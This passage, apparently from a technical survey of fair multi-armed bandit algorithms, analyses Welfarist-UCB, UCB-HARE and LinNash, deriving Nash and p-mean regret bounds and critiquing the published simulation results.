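2. After each pull, compute the margin w = 2√(2σ² log T / n) of every arm and its lower confidence bound μ̂ − w. Stop exploring once some arm has a positive lower bound and more than 192 a² σ² log T / (μ̂ − w)² pulls. Here a = 1 if p ≥ −1, and a = |p| if p is below −1.
3. In every later round, pull the arm with the largest index μ̂ + w.

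The random orders give each person the same 1/k chance of the best arm as independent draws would, and they keep the pull counts of any two arms within one of each other. A fixed rotation would also balance the counts, but anyone could then predict who gets the bad arms.

Since w² = 8σ² log T / n, the stopping rule requires μ̂ − w to exceed 4.9a times w. For p ≥ −1, exploration ends when some arm's observed average is about 5.9 times its margin w. The rule does not compare the arms with one another, so if they all have the same high mean, exploration ends quickly even though the data cannot show which arm is best.

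On the good event, no lower confidence bound exceeds μ*, so exploration cannot end before w has fallen below μ*/(4.9a). It has to end by the time w falls below μ*/(2 + 4.9a), because the best arm then meets the condition. Each arm therefore gets between 192 and 381 times a²σ² log T / μ*² pulls. (Sarkar and colleagues give wider limits of 128 and 512.)

This much exploration makes the ordinary margin small enough. UCB pulls an arm only if its mean is at least μ* − 2w, by the argument used for average regret. After exploration, 2w is at most 0.41 μ*/a, so on the good event each person served by UCB loses less than half of μ* in expected reward. NCB reaches a similar bound after about log T / μ* pulls per arm, because its margin narrows when the means are low.

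Suppose there are two arms, T is 100 million and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so σ can be 1/2. If the best mean is 0.9, Welfarist-UCB explores for about 3,200 rounds, compared with 155,000 for modified NCB. If the best mean is 0.01, it explores for about 26 million rounds, compared with 14 million. Welfarist-UCB has much smaller constants, so it explores for longer than modified NCB only when the best mean is below about 0.018.

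### Why the longer exploration is affordable

For Nash regret, the algorithm uses a = 1, and exploration lasts at most 381 kσ² log T / μ*² rounds. Each person in this phase has a prospect of at least μ*/k, so log(μ*/m_t) is at most log k. Nash regret is at most μ* times the average of these logarithms over all rounds, so exploration adds at most

381 σ² k log k log T / (μ* T)

This bound has the form C/μ*, so it grows as μ* falls, but the regret can never exceed μ*. The smaller of μ* and C/μ* is at most √C, so exploration adds at most 19.5 σ√(k log k log T / T) to the regret. Counting pulls in the usual way shows that the UCB phase adds at most 11.3 σ√(k log T / T). Failures of the good event add a term of order 1/T.

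The resulting rate is σ√(k log k log T / T), which Sarkar and colleagues prove. It is larger by a factor of √(log k) than the rate for modified NCB, whose regret from exploration does not depend on μ* and is of lower order. For Nash regret, replacing the multiplicative margin with an additive one therefore increases the rate by at most a factor of √(log k).

As with modified NCB, the bound μ*/k does not strictly apply to every prospect because the stopping time is random. But the random order assigns the best arm to a given round with probability 1/k. In that case the person gets the best arm if exploration is still going on, and an arm with a mean of at least 0.59 μ* if UCB has taken over on the good event, so only the constants change.

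The printed theorem has a constant of 256σ. With 25 arms and rewards between 0 and 1, its bound falls below 1 only after about 22 million rounds, while the steps above give a useful bound after fewer than 200,000. Sarkar and colleagues write that T ≥ k is enough for their theorem, but when T is close to k, the bound is far above any possible regret.

The algorithm sets a = 1 for every p ≥ −1, so it produces the same prospects for all of these values, and the bound on Nash regret also covers p between 0 and 1.

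### What the additive margin gains and loses

Welfarist-UCB allows individual rewards to be negative, as long as each arm's mean reward is nonnegative. For example, if the improvements in patients' scores under a treatment are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 20, about 46% of patients get worse. NCB cannot handle such rewards, because its index contains √μ̂, which is not a real number when the observed average is negative.

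Unlike NCB, the algorithm also needs no upper limit on μ*. If an arm has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 20, the additive margin depends on the standard deviation but not the mean. The user must instead know σ or an upper bound on it.

When rewards are 0 or 1, the additive margin can give a worse regret bound because it ignores the low variance of rewards with low means. In the basic version of NCB, the regret from the second phase is at most 16√(μ* k log T / T), which is 1.6√(k log T / T) when μ* = 0.01. The corresponding term for Welfarist-UCB is 5.7√(k log T / T) regardless of μ*. NCB has the smaller bound when μ* is below about 0.13.

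The approach also works when an arm's mean is a linear function of its features. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) uses a similar stopping rule in that setting.

### The bound for negative p

For negative p, let q = −p and measure how far the prospects fall short of μ* by

A = the average over all rounds of (μ*/m_t)^q − 1

If everyone has the best prospect, A is 0. In general, welfare is μ*(1 + A)^(−1/q). As a function of A, (1 + A)^(−1/q) is convex, so it lies above its tangent at 0, which is 1 − A/q. Hence

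p-mean regret ≤ μ* A / q

This short form of the step comes from *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, the later paper by Sarkar and colleagues. With it, we can bound the two phases separately and add the results.

During exploration, m_t is at least μ*/k, so each round adds at most k^q − 1 to the sum behind A. Multiplying by the largest possible number of exploration rounds and dividing by T gives a contribution of at most

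381 a² k (k^q − 1) σ² log T / (μ*² T)

In the UCB phase, Jensen's inequality on the good event replaces the prospects with the means of the arms that people actually receive. If such an arm has mean μ*(1 − x), the round adds (1 − x)^(−q) − 1. These terms are hard to sum directly, so the proof replaces them with linear ones:

(1 − x)^(−q) ≤ 1 + 2qx, for x between 0 and 1/(2a)

The left-hand side is convex in x, so we only need to check the two ends of the interval. At x = 0, both sides are 1. If q ≥ 1, the other end is x = 1/(2q), where the right-hand side is 2 and the left-hand side is at most 2, because (1 − 1/(2q))^q is at least 1/2 by Bernoulli's inequality. If q < 1, the other end is x = 1/2, where the inequality becomes 2^q ≤ 1 + q, which holds for every q between 0 and 1.

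The stopping rule includes p² because x must stay small. At p = −10, an arm with half the best mean gives (1/2)^(−10) = 1,024, while the linear bound would be only 11. The rule requires about 100 times as many pulls at p = −10 as at p = −1, which keeps x below about 0.04.

If the UCB phase pulls arm i N_i times, the arm's relative loss x is at most 4√2 σ√(log T / N_i) / μ*. These N_i rounds therefore add at most 8√2 qσ√(N_i log T) / μ* to the sum. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of √N_i over all arms is at most √(kT), so the whole phase contributes at most 8√2 qσ√(k log T / T) / μ* to A.

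Adding the two contributions and multiplying by μ*/q gives, apart from a term of order 1/T for failures of the good event,

p-mean regret ≤ 381 a² × ((k^q − 1)/q) × kσ² log T / (μ* T) + 11.3 σ√(k log T / T)

The first term again has the form C/μ*, so it can contribute at most √C. For p ≤ −1, a equals q, and this is at most

19.5 σ √( |p| k^(|p|+1) log T / T )

which has the order k^((|p|+1)/2) / √T in k and T. The exponent |p| + 1 under the root has two sources. A factor of k^|p| comes from the 1/k chance of getting the best arm during exploration, and another factor of k comes from having k arms to explore. The theorem of Sarkar and colleagues has a factor of |p| where this calculation has √|p|, because their proof uses the trivial bound for every μ* up to a threshold proportional to |p|.

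For p between −1 and 0, a is 1 and √C is of order σ√(k × ((k^q − 1)/q) × log T / T). As p approaches 0, (k^q − 1)/q tends to log k, so the bound approaches the Nash regret bound. The printed proof uses k^q in place of k^q − 1, which would make the bound grow without limit as p approaches 0. It avoids this only by taking an exploration length proportional to p², which the algorithm does not use in this range.

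With 10 arms, the factor k^((|p|+1)/2) is 10 at p = −1, 32 at p = −2 and 1,000 at p = −5. Ignoring other factors, the regret bound falls below 1 only after 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000 rounds respectively. Sarkar and colleagues call this "no free fairness", although their later paper achieves a smaller power of k.

The new bounds also improve on those of Explore-then-UCB. For p between −1 and 0, the new rate is at most k/√T, which is smaller than the older rate of k^(3/4) T^(−1/4) whenever T is larger than k. For p below −1, the older bound can be smaller, but Sarkar and colleagues show that this happens only when both bounds exceed 1. At p = −2, ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound is smaller only if T is below k^(8/3), while the new bound falls below 1 once T exceeds k³ and the older one once T exceeds k⁴.

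### The simulations

Krishna and colleagues compared Explore-then-UCB with NCB and plain UCB on problems with 50 arms, averaging over 30 runs. For rewards of 0 or 1 and T = 100,000, they report these regrets:

| p | Plain UCB | NCB | Explore-then-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.214 | 0.304 | 0.320 |
| −1 | 0.964 | 0.377 | 0.232 |
| −2 | 0.964 | 0.409 | 0.242 |

The difference between NCB and Explore-then-UCB mostly reflects how long they explore. NCB picks arms at random for 61% of the run whatever p is. Explore-then-UCB also does so for 61% of the run at p = 1, but for only 0.3% at p = −2. In the experiments with other reward distributions, T was 20,000, but NCB's formula gives about 25,500 exploration rounds. NCB therefore never used its confidence bound, so these results don't show which margin is better.

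Some of the published numbers cannot be right. At p = 0, all three algorithms have a regret of 0.964, the value it would have if welfare were zero, probably because the product of 100,000 numbers below 1 was too small for the computer to store. NCB's regret also falls from 0.304 at p = 1 to 0.229 at p = 0.5, although lowering p can only raise an algorithm's regret. The entries for NCB and Explore-then-UCB at p = 0.5 are probably swapped.

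The 0.964 figure for plain UCB at negative p is also doubtful. Every arm had a mean of at least 0.005, and a few hundred pulls of the worst arms could not reduce welfare to zero at p = −1. Plain UCB starts by pulling the arms in a fixed order, so one early person gets the worst arm in all 30 runs. If the simulation estimated prospects from observed rewards, that person's estimate could easily have been zero, which would make the whole power mean zero.

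Sarkar and colleagues also used 50 arms, and they averaged their results over 50 runs. In their first test, the rewards were 0 or 1, and the means were drawn uniformly between 0.005 and 1. Welfarist-UCB's Nash regret fell much faster than NCB's as T grew. In their second test, the rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 20, and the means were drawn uniformly between 10 and 1,000. Welfarist-UCB again had lower Nash regret than NCB, and it outperformed Explore-then-UCB at p = 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Welfarist-UCB's regret rose as p fell. The paper plots these results but doesn't give numerical values.

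The normal rewards make the problem very easy for an adaptive stopping rule. With 50 arms, the best mean is probably about 980, or 49 standard deviations above zero. At T = 100,000, Welfarist-UCB would stop exploring within 150 rounds, after two or three pulls of each arm. Explore-then-UCB would explore for 23,100 rounds at p = 0.5, 6,460 at p = −0.5 and 913 at p = −1.5. Both competitors also assume rewards between 0 and 1, and the description of the experiments omits how their margins were adapted to rewards in the hundreds.

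An additive margin needs the most exploration when the best mean is low compared with the noise, and neither test covers that case. The comparison also omits plain UCB, so the curves do not show how much the exploration phase helps. Because the means are evenly spread, random exploration does much less harm here than in the worst case. A randomly chosen arm in the second test has an expected reward of about 505, roughly half the best mean, while the proof allows for one-fiftieth of the best mean. At p = −1.5, such a round counts 2.7 times as much in the sum as a round with the best arm, compared with 354 times in the worst case.

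*Price of Fairness in Bandits* includes a harder test, with 200 arms and normal rewards. Five arms have means of 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, and the other 195 have a mean of 10. Under Welfarist-UCB, the expected reward stays at about 25 throughout the exploration phase and then jumps to 1,000. At p = −2, each exploration round counts 1,600 times as much as a round with the best arm.

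## The price of strong fairness in the number of arms

When p is negative, Welfarist-UCB's guarantee worsens quickly as the number of arms grows. With q = −p, its regret bound is of order k^((q+1)/2)/√T, while the only general lower bound was the √(k/T) inherited from average regret. At q = 2 with 100 arms, these differ by a factor of 100. In *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, posted in July 2026, Sarkar and colleagues closed this gap up to logarithms. They proved that for any fixed q the best possible rate is

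σ √( k^max(1,q) / T )

For q up to 1, the exponent of k is therefore the same as for average regret. For q above 1, fairness raises the exponent from 1/2 to q/2, and no algorithm can avoid this. The extra factor of √k in Welfarist-UCB's bound comes from exploring all arms equally.

### How one person can limit everyone's welfare

M_{−q} is at most T^(1/q) times the smallest prospect, so one badly treated person can keep the welfare of the whole run low. With 10,000 people and q = 2, a single prospect of 0.001 keeps welfare at or below 0.1, however well everyone else does.

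Exploration produces very low prospects when only one arm is good. Before it has learned anything, an algorithm can give each person at most a 1/k chance of that arm. A person with prospect μ*/k adds k^q times as much to the sum of m_t^(−q) as a person with prospect μ*. With 16 arms and q = 2, that is 256 times as much. Regret therefore depends on how quickly an algorithm raises people's chance of the good arm above 1/k.

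### A lower bound for every algorithm

The proof uses k problems, in which every arm has normal rewards with standard deviation σ. In problem j, arm j has mean μ and every other arm has mean 0. Let a_{j,t} be the probability that the algorithm pulls arm j in round t of problem j. Since the other arms have mean 0, person t's prospect is μ × a_{j,t}.

An algorithm could do perfectly on problem 3 by always pulling arm 3, so the proof averages over all k problems. Let s_t be the average of a_{1,t}, …, a_{k,t}. The function x^(−q) is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

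( a_{1,t}^(−q) + … + a_{k,t}^(−q) ) / k ≥ s_t^(−q)

in every round. Hence there is at least one problem j on which the average of a_{j,t}^(−q) over the rounds is no smaller than the average of s_t^(−q). If s_t stays low for long, the algorithm has high regret on that problem.

To raise s_t, the algorithm has to learn which arm is good. Suppose someone picks one of the k problems at random, and let I_t be the mutual information between that choice and everything the algorithm has observed before round t. Mutual information measures how much the observations reduce uncertainty on average. It is 0 at the start and would be log k if the observations identified the good arm for certain. By a version of Fano's inequality, an algorithm can pull the good arm with probability s, for s of at least 1/k, only if I_t is at least

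d(s) = s log(ks) + (1 − s) log( k(1 − s)/(k − 1) )

With 16 arms, log k is 2.77. Raising the chance of choosing the good arm from 1/16 to 1/2 requires information of 0.73, but doubling it to 1/8 requires only 0.026.

There is also a limit on how fast information can arrive. Let λ = μ²/(2σ²), which is the relative entropy between the rewards of the good arm and those of a bad one. It measures how well a single reward tells them apart. In each round,

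I_{t+1} − I_t ≤ λ s_t

so an algorithm that rarely pulls the good arm is also slow to find out which arm is good. Sarkar and colleagues remark that only pulls of the good arm provide information. This is not quite right, since a low reward is evidence against the arm that gave it. The inequality still holds, because it limits the information from both kinds of pull, averaged over the k problems.

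Raising s_t from 1/k to 2/k requires information of at least 0.38/k. Until the algorithm has that much, s_t is at most 2/k, so each round adds at most 2λ/k of information. This stage therefore lasts at least 0.19/λ rounds, or the whole run if T is smaller. In each of these rounds s_t^(−q) is at least (k/2)^q, so its sum over the stage is at least on the order of k^q/λ. The published proof integrates over a range of values of s_t and gives the same order.

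Let A be the average of s_t^(−q) over the run, minus 1. On at least one of the problems, welfare is at most μ(1 + A)^(−1/q). The cost just calculated makes A at least of order k^q/(λT), which equals 2σ²k^q/(μ²T), unless the run is too short for the algorithm to leave the first stage. A larger μ makes each mistake more expensive but also makes the good arm easier to find. With μ = σ√(k^q/T), A is at least a constant that depends only on q, so the regret is at least a constant fraction of μ:

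p-mean regret ≥ c_q σ k^(q/2) / √T

The theorem assumes at least eight arms. When q is below 1, the inherited bound is the larger of the two, so the combined rate contains max(1, q).

The calculation also shows why the exponent is q and not q + 1. Testing a single arm takes on the order of 1/λ pulls. The lower bound allows s_t to double in about that time, which cuts the loss per round by a factor of 2^q. Uniform exploration keeps s_t at 1/k until it has tested all k arms, which takes about k/λ rounds with a loss of k^q each.

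### The general inequality

Sarkar and colleagues also state the argument in a general form, which they call an information-cost inequality. Let c(s) be the cost of a round in which the chance of success is s, φ(s) the information needed to reach that chance, and λψ(s) the most information that such a round can add. The cost c must not increase with s, ψ must be positive and not decrease, and φ must rise steadily from 0 at the starting chance s₀. Then for any target s* above s₀,

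c(s_1) + … + c(s_T) ≥ min{ c(s*) × T, (1/λ) ∫ c(s) φ′(s)/ψ(s) ds }

where the integral runs from s₀ to s*. If the algorithm never gathers enough information for the target, it pays at least c(s*) in every round. Otherwise, it has to pass through every level of information on the way. At the level that allows a chance of s, one more unit of information takes at least 1/(λψ(s)) rounds, and each of them costs at least c(s). The bound for negative p is the case with c(s) = s^(−q) − 1, φ = d, ψ(s) = s, s₀ = 1/k and s* = 1/2.

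According to the paper, the inequality should be useful well beyond negative power means. However, it is much weaker when the cost function penalizes low chances of success less heavily. For average regret, the cost is c(s) = 1 − s, and the integral is only of order (log k)². The resulting lower bound is of order σ log k/√T, whereas the correct order is σ√(k/T). With 10,000 arms, log k is about 9 and √k is 100.

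The weakness comes from the limit λs_t on information per round. Once an algorithm has found the good arm, pulling it again reveals almost nothing new, but the limit still allows a full λ of information per pull. This matters little when q is large, because most of the regret arises before the algorithm finds the good arm. For q below 1, the inequality gives only k^(q/2), so the theorem uses the inherited bound there.

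### UCB-HARE

If the number of pulls needed to recognise the good arm were known, an algorithm could test one arm that many times, then a second, and so on. Each test would have a 1/k chance of finding the good arm. Once the algorithm had found it, it could give it to some people while it went on testing the others. UCB-HARE, short for Harmonic Anchored Rank Exploration, does something similar without knowing the number. It works as follows:

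1. Put the arms in a random order, so that each arm has a rank from 1 to k.
2. Take the rounds in pairs. A fixed schedule names one rank to test in each pair, and a fair coin decides which of the two people gets the arm with that rank.
3. For the other person, compute each arm's lower confidence bound, μ̂ − σ√(2L/n), where L = log(8kT/δ) and δ is a small failure probability, usually 1/T. If the largest lower bound, B, is positive, pull the arm that has it. This arm is called the anchor. If no arm has a positive lower bound, pull the scheduled arm again.
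4. After each pair, check whether B is positive and every arm has at least 32σ²L/B² pulls. If so, stop testing and follow ordinary UCB from then on.

The schedule takes the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … in turn and lists the divisors of each, leaving out any that exceed k. With five arms it begins

1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 4, 1, 5, 1, 2, 3, …

The last three terms come from the divisors of 6, which are 1, 2, 3 and 6, with 6 left out because there is no rank 6. Since every r-th number is divisible by r, the schedule tests rank r in proportion to 1/r. With five arms, rank 1 gets 44% of the tests in the long run, rank 2 gets 22% and rank 5 gets 9%.

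This pattern works for any required number of pulls. After b pairs, the schedule has tested rank r at least b/(rH_k) − 2 times, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. If recognising the good arm takes n pulls, each of the first r ranks has had that many after about r × H_k × n pairs. If n were known in advance, r × n pairs would be enough, so not knowing it multiplies the number of pairs by about H_k, which is 2.3 with five arms and 3.4 with 16.

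The coin matters because the welfare measure uses ex-ante rewards. If the first person in each pair always got the scheduled arm, half the population could have an ex-ante reward of only μ*/k throughout the testing phase. With the coin, everyone has an even chance of getting the anchor once one has been found. Any arm whose mean is clearly above zero keeps ex-ante rewards from being extremely low, so the anchor need not be the best arm.

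The algorithm needs to know T and σ but, unlike Welfarist-UCB, does not use q. Its guarantees for all negative p therefore hold for the same run, although the constants depend on q.

### Why prospects rise during testing

The proof of the upper bound starts from the inequality that p-mean regret is at most μ*A/q, where A is now the average of (μ*/m_t)^q − 1 over the rounds. It then bounds A separately for the testing phase and the UCB phase.

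The good event, in which all the margins σ√(2L/n) hold, has probability at least 1 − δ/4. Let n* be 128σ²L/μ*², rounded up. Once the best arm has had n* pulls, its margin is at most μ*/8, so on the good event its lower confidence bound is at least μ* − 2 × μ*/8 = 3μ*/4. The anchor has the largest lower bound, so its mean is also at least 3μ*/4.

Now suppose the first a ranks have all had n* pulls. The best arm is among them with probability a/k, because the ranking is random. If it is, the coin gives each person in the pair an even chance of an anchor with mean at least 3μ*/4. Allowing for failures of the good event, everyone's prospect is at least about a quarter of μ* × a/k. Before any rank has had enough pulls, the scheduled tests alone give everyone a prospect of at least μ*/(4k). So in every round,

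m_t ≥ (μ*/4) × max(1, a)/k

The proof multiplies these probabilities, which requires the ranking, the coins and the good event to be independent. They are independent if we treat each arm's rewards as drawn in advance. The algorithm checks its stopping rule only between pairs, so whether it is still testing cannot depend on the current pair's coin.

As testing continues, a rises from 0 to k. Let S be H_k × n*, rounded up. In the proof, each value of a lasts for 8S pairs, during which a round adds at most (4k/a)^q to the total penalty. Adding up these contributions, including the rounds before a reaches 1 and some at the end, gives a total of at most

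34 × 4^q × S × K, where K = (k/1)^q + (k/2)^q + … + (k/k)^q

The first few terms make up most of K when q is large. With 16 arms and q = 2, the sum is 256 + 64 + 28 + 16 + … + 1 = 406. Under uniform exploration, all 16 terms would be 256, for a total of 4,096. In general, K is of order k for q below 1, k log k for q = 1, and k^q for q above 1.

On the good event, testing ends within 18kS rounds. The stopping rule makes every margin at most B/4, and B is at most μ*, so UCB afterwards pulls only arms with a mean of at least μ*/2. Prospects are then at least μ*/4, after allowing for failures of the good event. In this range, the proof can replace the penalty with ordinary regret:

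(μ*/m_t)^q − 1 ≤ q × 4^(q+1) × (μ* − m_t)/μ*

The usual count of pulls bounds the total ordinary regret by 4√2 σ√(kTL), plus a small term for failures of the good event.

As with Welfarist-UCB, the loss from testing contains a term of the form C/μ*, which can contribute at most √C. The result is

p-mean regret ≤ C_q ( σ√(H_k K L/T) + μ* H_k K/T + μ* δ )

where C_q depends only on q. For large T, the first term dominates. Substituting the order of K gives the same power of k as the lower bound, with additional logarithms from H_k and L, and from K when q = 1.

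### Sixteen arms at p = −2

Suppose a trial has 16 treatments, σ = 1 and p = −2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates give these horizons for a regret of 0.1:

| Rate | Factor multiplying σ/√T | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret, k^(1/2) | 4 | 1,600 |
| Best possible at p = −2, k^(q/2) | 16 | 25,600 |
| Uniform exploration at p = −2, k^((q+1)/2) | 64 | 409,600 |

Moving from average regret to p = −2 thus multiplies the horizon by 16, and uniform exploration multiplies it by 16 again. For any q ≥ 1, the first factor is k^(q−1) and the second is k. At p = −5, the first factor would be 65,536.

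These horizons are useful for comparing rates but not for planning a trial. If the calculation keeps H_k and the exact sum K, the factor for UCB-HARE is √(3.38 × 406), or 37, and the horizon becomes 137,000 rounds.

The actual requirement is higher still. Suppose one arm has mean 1, the other 15 have mean 0, and T = 25,600. With δ = 1/T, UCB-HARE's stopping rule requires at least 805 pulls of every arm, which the schedule cannot provide within the run. Each person therefore has a 1/2 chance of getting the scheduled arm throughout the run, and that is the good arm only one time in 16. No one's prospect can exceed about 0.53, so regret is at least 0.47. Welfarist-UCB also fails to finish exploring and does worse, giving everyone a prospect of 1/16 and a regret of 0.94.

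The constants in the proofs are further apart. For this example, the published argument integrates over success chances from 2/k to 4/k and gives a lower bound of only about 0.15σ/√T. Integrating over the full range from 1/k to 1/2 raises the bound to 2.2σ/√T. The upper-bound proof gives about 58,000σ/√T, including logarithms, so with σ = 1 the guarantee falls below 1 only after about 3.4 billion rounds. The two theorems determine the power of k but leave the actual regret at realistic horizons very uncertain.

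### The simulations

In the first of four experiments, Sarkar and colleagues compared UCB-HARE with Welfarist-UCB and Explore-then-UCB at p = −0.5, −2 and −20, averaging over 50 runs. They used the same design as the 2025 test with normal rewards and 50 arms, but with a horizon of one million rounds. UCB-HARE's regret fell fastest at all three values of p. In the second experiment, on the same kind of problem, UCB-HARE's regret rose as p went from −1 to −5, −10 and −20. They plot these results but give no numerical values.

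The third experiment used the 200-arm problem in which Welfarist-UCB's expected reward stays at about 25 throughout exploration. Over 5,000 rounds at p = −2, UCB-HARE's expected reward rose to 1,000 in steps, one for each better anchor. The paper presents this as matching the rising floor in the proof. The plot shows how anchors work, but it comes from a single run with one random ranking, so it doesn't show people's prospects before the run began. The ex-ante reward, which measures those prospects, averages over all rankings and would therefore rise more smoothly.

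The fourth experiment tested how regret depends on k, the number of arms. One arm had a mean of 1,000, a group of arms had a mean of 950, and the rest had a mean of 10. Sarkar and colleagues compared 10 arms with 100 at p = −1, −2 and −5, using a standard deviation of 1, horizons of up to one million rounds, and again 50 runs. At p = −1, Welfarist-UCB and UCB-HARE performed similarly. At −2 and −5, Welfarist-UCB's regret tended to stay near its starting value, while UCB-HARE performed better. At −10 and −20, both regret curves flattened, though UCB-HARE kept improving for longer.

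The paper attributes the similar results at p = −1 to both algorithms having the rate √(k/T) when q is at most 1, but its table of bounds gives k/√T for Welfarist-UCB at q = 1. Going from 10 to 100 arms multiplies that bound by 10, but multiplies √k by only 3.2. A more likely explanation is that this problem is easier than the worst case, since several arms are nearly as good as the best.

The noise in this experiment is also too low to test the main rate. With 100 arms, p = −2 and T = one million, the leading term σ√(k^q/T) is 0.1, but the additional term μ*k^q/T is 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. A single pull distinguishes a mean of 950 from a mean of 10, so nearly all the regret comes from having to try unknown arms. Uniform exploration may still be slower here, but the curves cannot be used to confirm the difference between k^(q/2) and k^((q+1)/2).

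Averaging over 50 runs causes another problem at very negative p. Suppose a person has a 5% chance of getting an arm with mean 1,000 and otherwise gets one with mean 10, so their true prospect is 59.5. There is an 8% chance that they never get the good arm in the 50 runs. Their estimated prospect would then be 10, and at p = −2 they would count 35 times as much as they should. By Jensen's inequality, noisy estimates of the prospects raise the expected average of m_t^(−q) even when they are unbiased, and the distortion grows with q.

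### When the best mean is large

The term μ*H_kK/T in the upper bound looks minor because it shrinks faster than 1/√T. But some term of this kind is unavoidable, and it can be large when μ* is large compared with σ. Suppose there is no noise, one arm always gives μ* and the others always give 0. By round t, an algorithm has tried at most t − 1 arms. Averaged over the k possible positions of the good arm, its chance of pulling that arm in round t is therefore at most t/k. Applying Jensen's inequality as before shows that, for at least one position,

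p-mean regret ≥ μ* ( 1 − (1 + (K − k)/T)^(−1/q) )

With 16 arms, q = 2 and T = 25,600, this lower bound is 0.0075μ*. That is negligible if μ* = 1, but if μ* = 100, the regret is at least 0.75. Adding noise with σ = 1 can only make the problem harder, but the rate σk^(q/2)/√T suggests a regret of only 0.1.

The paper defines minimax regret as the worst case over all nonnegative means, with no upper limit. Every algorithm's worst-case regret is then infinite, because the bound above grows in proportion to μ*. Sarkar and colleagues say they treat the means and σ as constants, and the matching rate needs some such restriction. In their upper bound, the leading term dominates once T is at least about μ*²H_kK/σ², which is about 14 million rounds for the example with μ* = 100 and σ = 1. The theorem for Welfarist-UCB in their 2025 paper has no term in μ*/T, but it needs one for the same reason.

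### How negative p can be

The matching rate also assumes that q stays fixed as k and T grow. The proof's constants rise quickly with q, contributing a factor of about 66 × 2^q/√q to the leading term, which is 187 at q = 2 and 21,000 at q = 10. The lower bound's constant shrinks as q grows, so the range that the theorems allow for the true regret widens. The theorems do not cover the case where a designer makes p more negative as the trial gets larger.

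Regret cannot vanish if p is too negative relative to the number of rounds T. *Tight Approximation Algorithms for p-Mean Welfare Under Subadditive Valuations* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2020), which studies how to divide goods among n people, proves that if p is at most −n log₂ n, the power mean of n nonnegative numbers is at most 2^(1/n) times the smallest one. Krishna and colleagues apply this to the T people in a bandit run. In the earlier example of two arms with means 1 and 0, the first person has a prospect of at most 1/2 in one arrangement, so welfare is at most 2^(1/T)/2 once p is below −T log₂ T. Regret therefore stays near or above 1/2 for every large T.

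The threshold is correct but far more extreme than necessary, since for a million people it requires a p below about −20 million. In this example, the simpler bound T^(1/q) × m_min falls below 1 once q exceeds log₂ T, or about 20, so regret does not vanish if q is a fixed multiple of log₂ T greater than 1. If the multiple is below 1 and there is no noise, regret vanishes, because one pull reveals the better arm and the first person adds 2^q to the sum, where 2^q is much less than T. The limit for two arms is therefore of order log T. Krishna and colleagues had shown vanishing regret for their own algorithm only up to |p| of about that order, leaving the range between log T and T log T open.

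With more arms, the limit applies at less negative values of p. If only one of k arms is good, some placement of that arm gives the first person an expected reward of at most μ*/k, so welfare is at most T^(1/q) × μ*/k, where q = −p. This bound is below μ* once k^q exceeds T. With 16 treatments and a million patients, that means p below about −5. At p = −10, welfare under the worst placement is at most a quarter of μ*, whatever the algorithm does for the other 999,999 patients.

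## Linear rewards and private data

The guarantees for k separate arms weaken as k grows, because pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others. Real options often have features in common. If each treatment is a mixture of ten drugs, the results of one mixture carry information about similar mixtures, and there may be infinitely many to choose from. A linear bandit models this by treating each arm as a vector x of d numbers, with the mean reward

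⟨x, θ*⟩ = x_1 θ*_1 + … + x_d θ*_d

The unknown vector θ* is the same for all arms. The best mean μ* is the largest value of ⟨x, θ*⟩ over the set X of available arms. Nash regret and p-mean regret are defined as before, and every arm must still have a nonnegative mean.

The algorithm estimates θ* by least squares. After n pulls of arms x_1, …, x_n with rewards r_1, …, r_n, let V be the sum of the matrices x_s x_sᵀ. The estimate is then

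θ̂ = V⁻¹ (r_1 x_1 + … + r_n x_n)

and the estimated reward of any arm x is ⟨x, θ̂⟩, even if nobody has received that arm. When the noise in each reward has standard deviation σ, this estimate has standard deviation σ√(xᵀV⁻¹x). Separate arms are the special case in which arm i has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Then d equals k, and xᵀV⁻¹x is 1/n_i.

The best possible rate for average regret with infinitely many arms is d/√T, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 arms in ten dimensions, d is 10 while √k is 100, so using the linear structure cuts the required horizon by a factor of about 100.

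### Exploring in d dimensions

Uniform exploration gives each early person a 1/k chance of the best arm, which is little protection when k is huge. Sawarni, Pal and Barman (2023) give an example in *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* where every arm but one is orthogonal to θ* and so has mean zero. With 10,000 arms and μ* = 0.5, each person's expected reward during uniform exploration is 0.00005. At p = −2, such a round contributes 100 million times as much to the sum inside the power mean as a round with the best arm. With infinitely many arms, the expected reward can be zero.

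The LinNash algorithm tosses a fair coin in each round of its opening phase. On heads, it draws an arm from a distribution that keeps the expected reward high. On tails, it takes the next arm from a list designed to make the estimates accurate.

The distribution for heads comes from geometry. Take the convex hull of the arms, which is the set of all their weighted averages, and the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it, called the John ellipsoid. Let c be its centre. By a classical theorem, enlarging the ellipsoid d times about c makes it cover the whole hull. The best arm x* therefore lies in the enlarged ellipsoid, and the point

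y = c − (x* − c)/d

on the opposite side of the centre lies in the original one. Since y is an average of arms, its mean reward cannot be negative, which gives

⟨c, θ*⟩ ≥ μ*/(d + 1)

The centre is a weighted average of at most d + 1 arms. Drawing one of these arms with probability equal to its weight gives an expected reward of at least μ*/(d + 1). The coin selects this draw half the time, so the expected reward in each round is at least μ*/(2(d + 1)). In ten dimensions this is μ*/22, regardless of the number of arms.

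The list for tails follows a D-optimal design. A design gives each arm x a weight λ_x, and the D-optimal weights maximise the determinant of U = Σ λ_x x xᵀ. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, these weights also minimise the largest value of xᵀU⁻¹x over all arms, and that minimum is d. After n pulls in these proportions, every arm's estimate has a standard deviation of at most σ√(d/n). The design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different arms.

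In *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, which uses the same opening mixture, Sarkar and colleagues warn that following the D-optimal design alone may select arms with very small expected rewards. This is a danger only if the order is predictable. Writing x* as UU⁻¹x* gives

μ* = the sum over the design's arms of λ_x ⟨x, θ*⟩ (xᵀU⁻¹x*)

The last factor is at most d by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and no mean is negative, so an arm drawn at random from the design has an expected reward of at least μ*/d. Shuffling the list would protect early patients slightly better than the coin does, and the algorithm would not need the ellipsoid.

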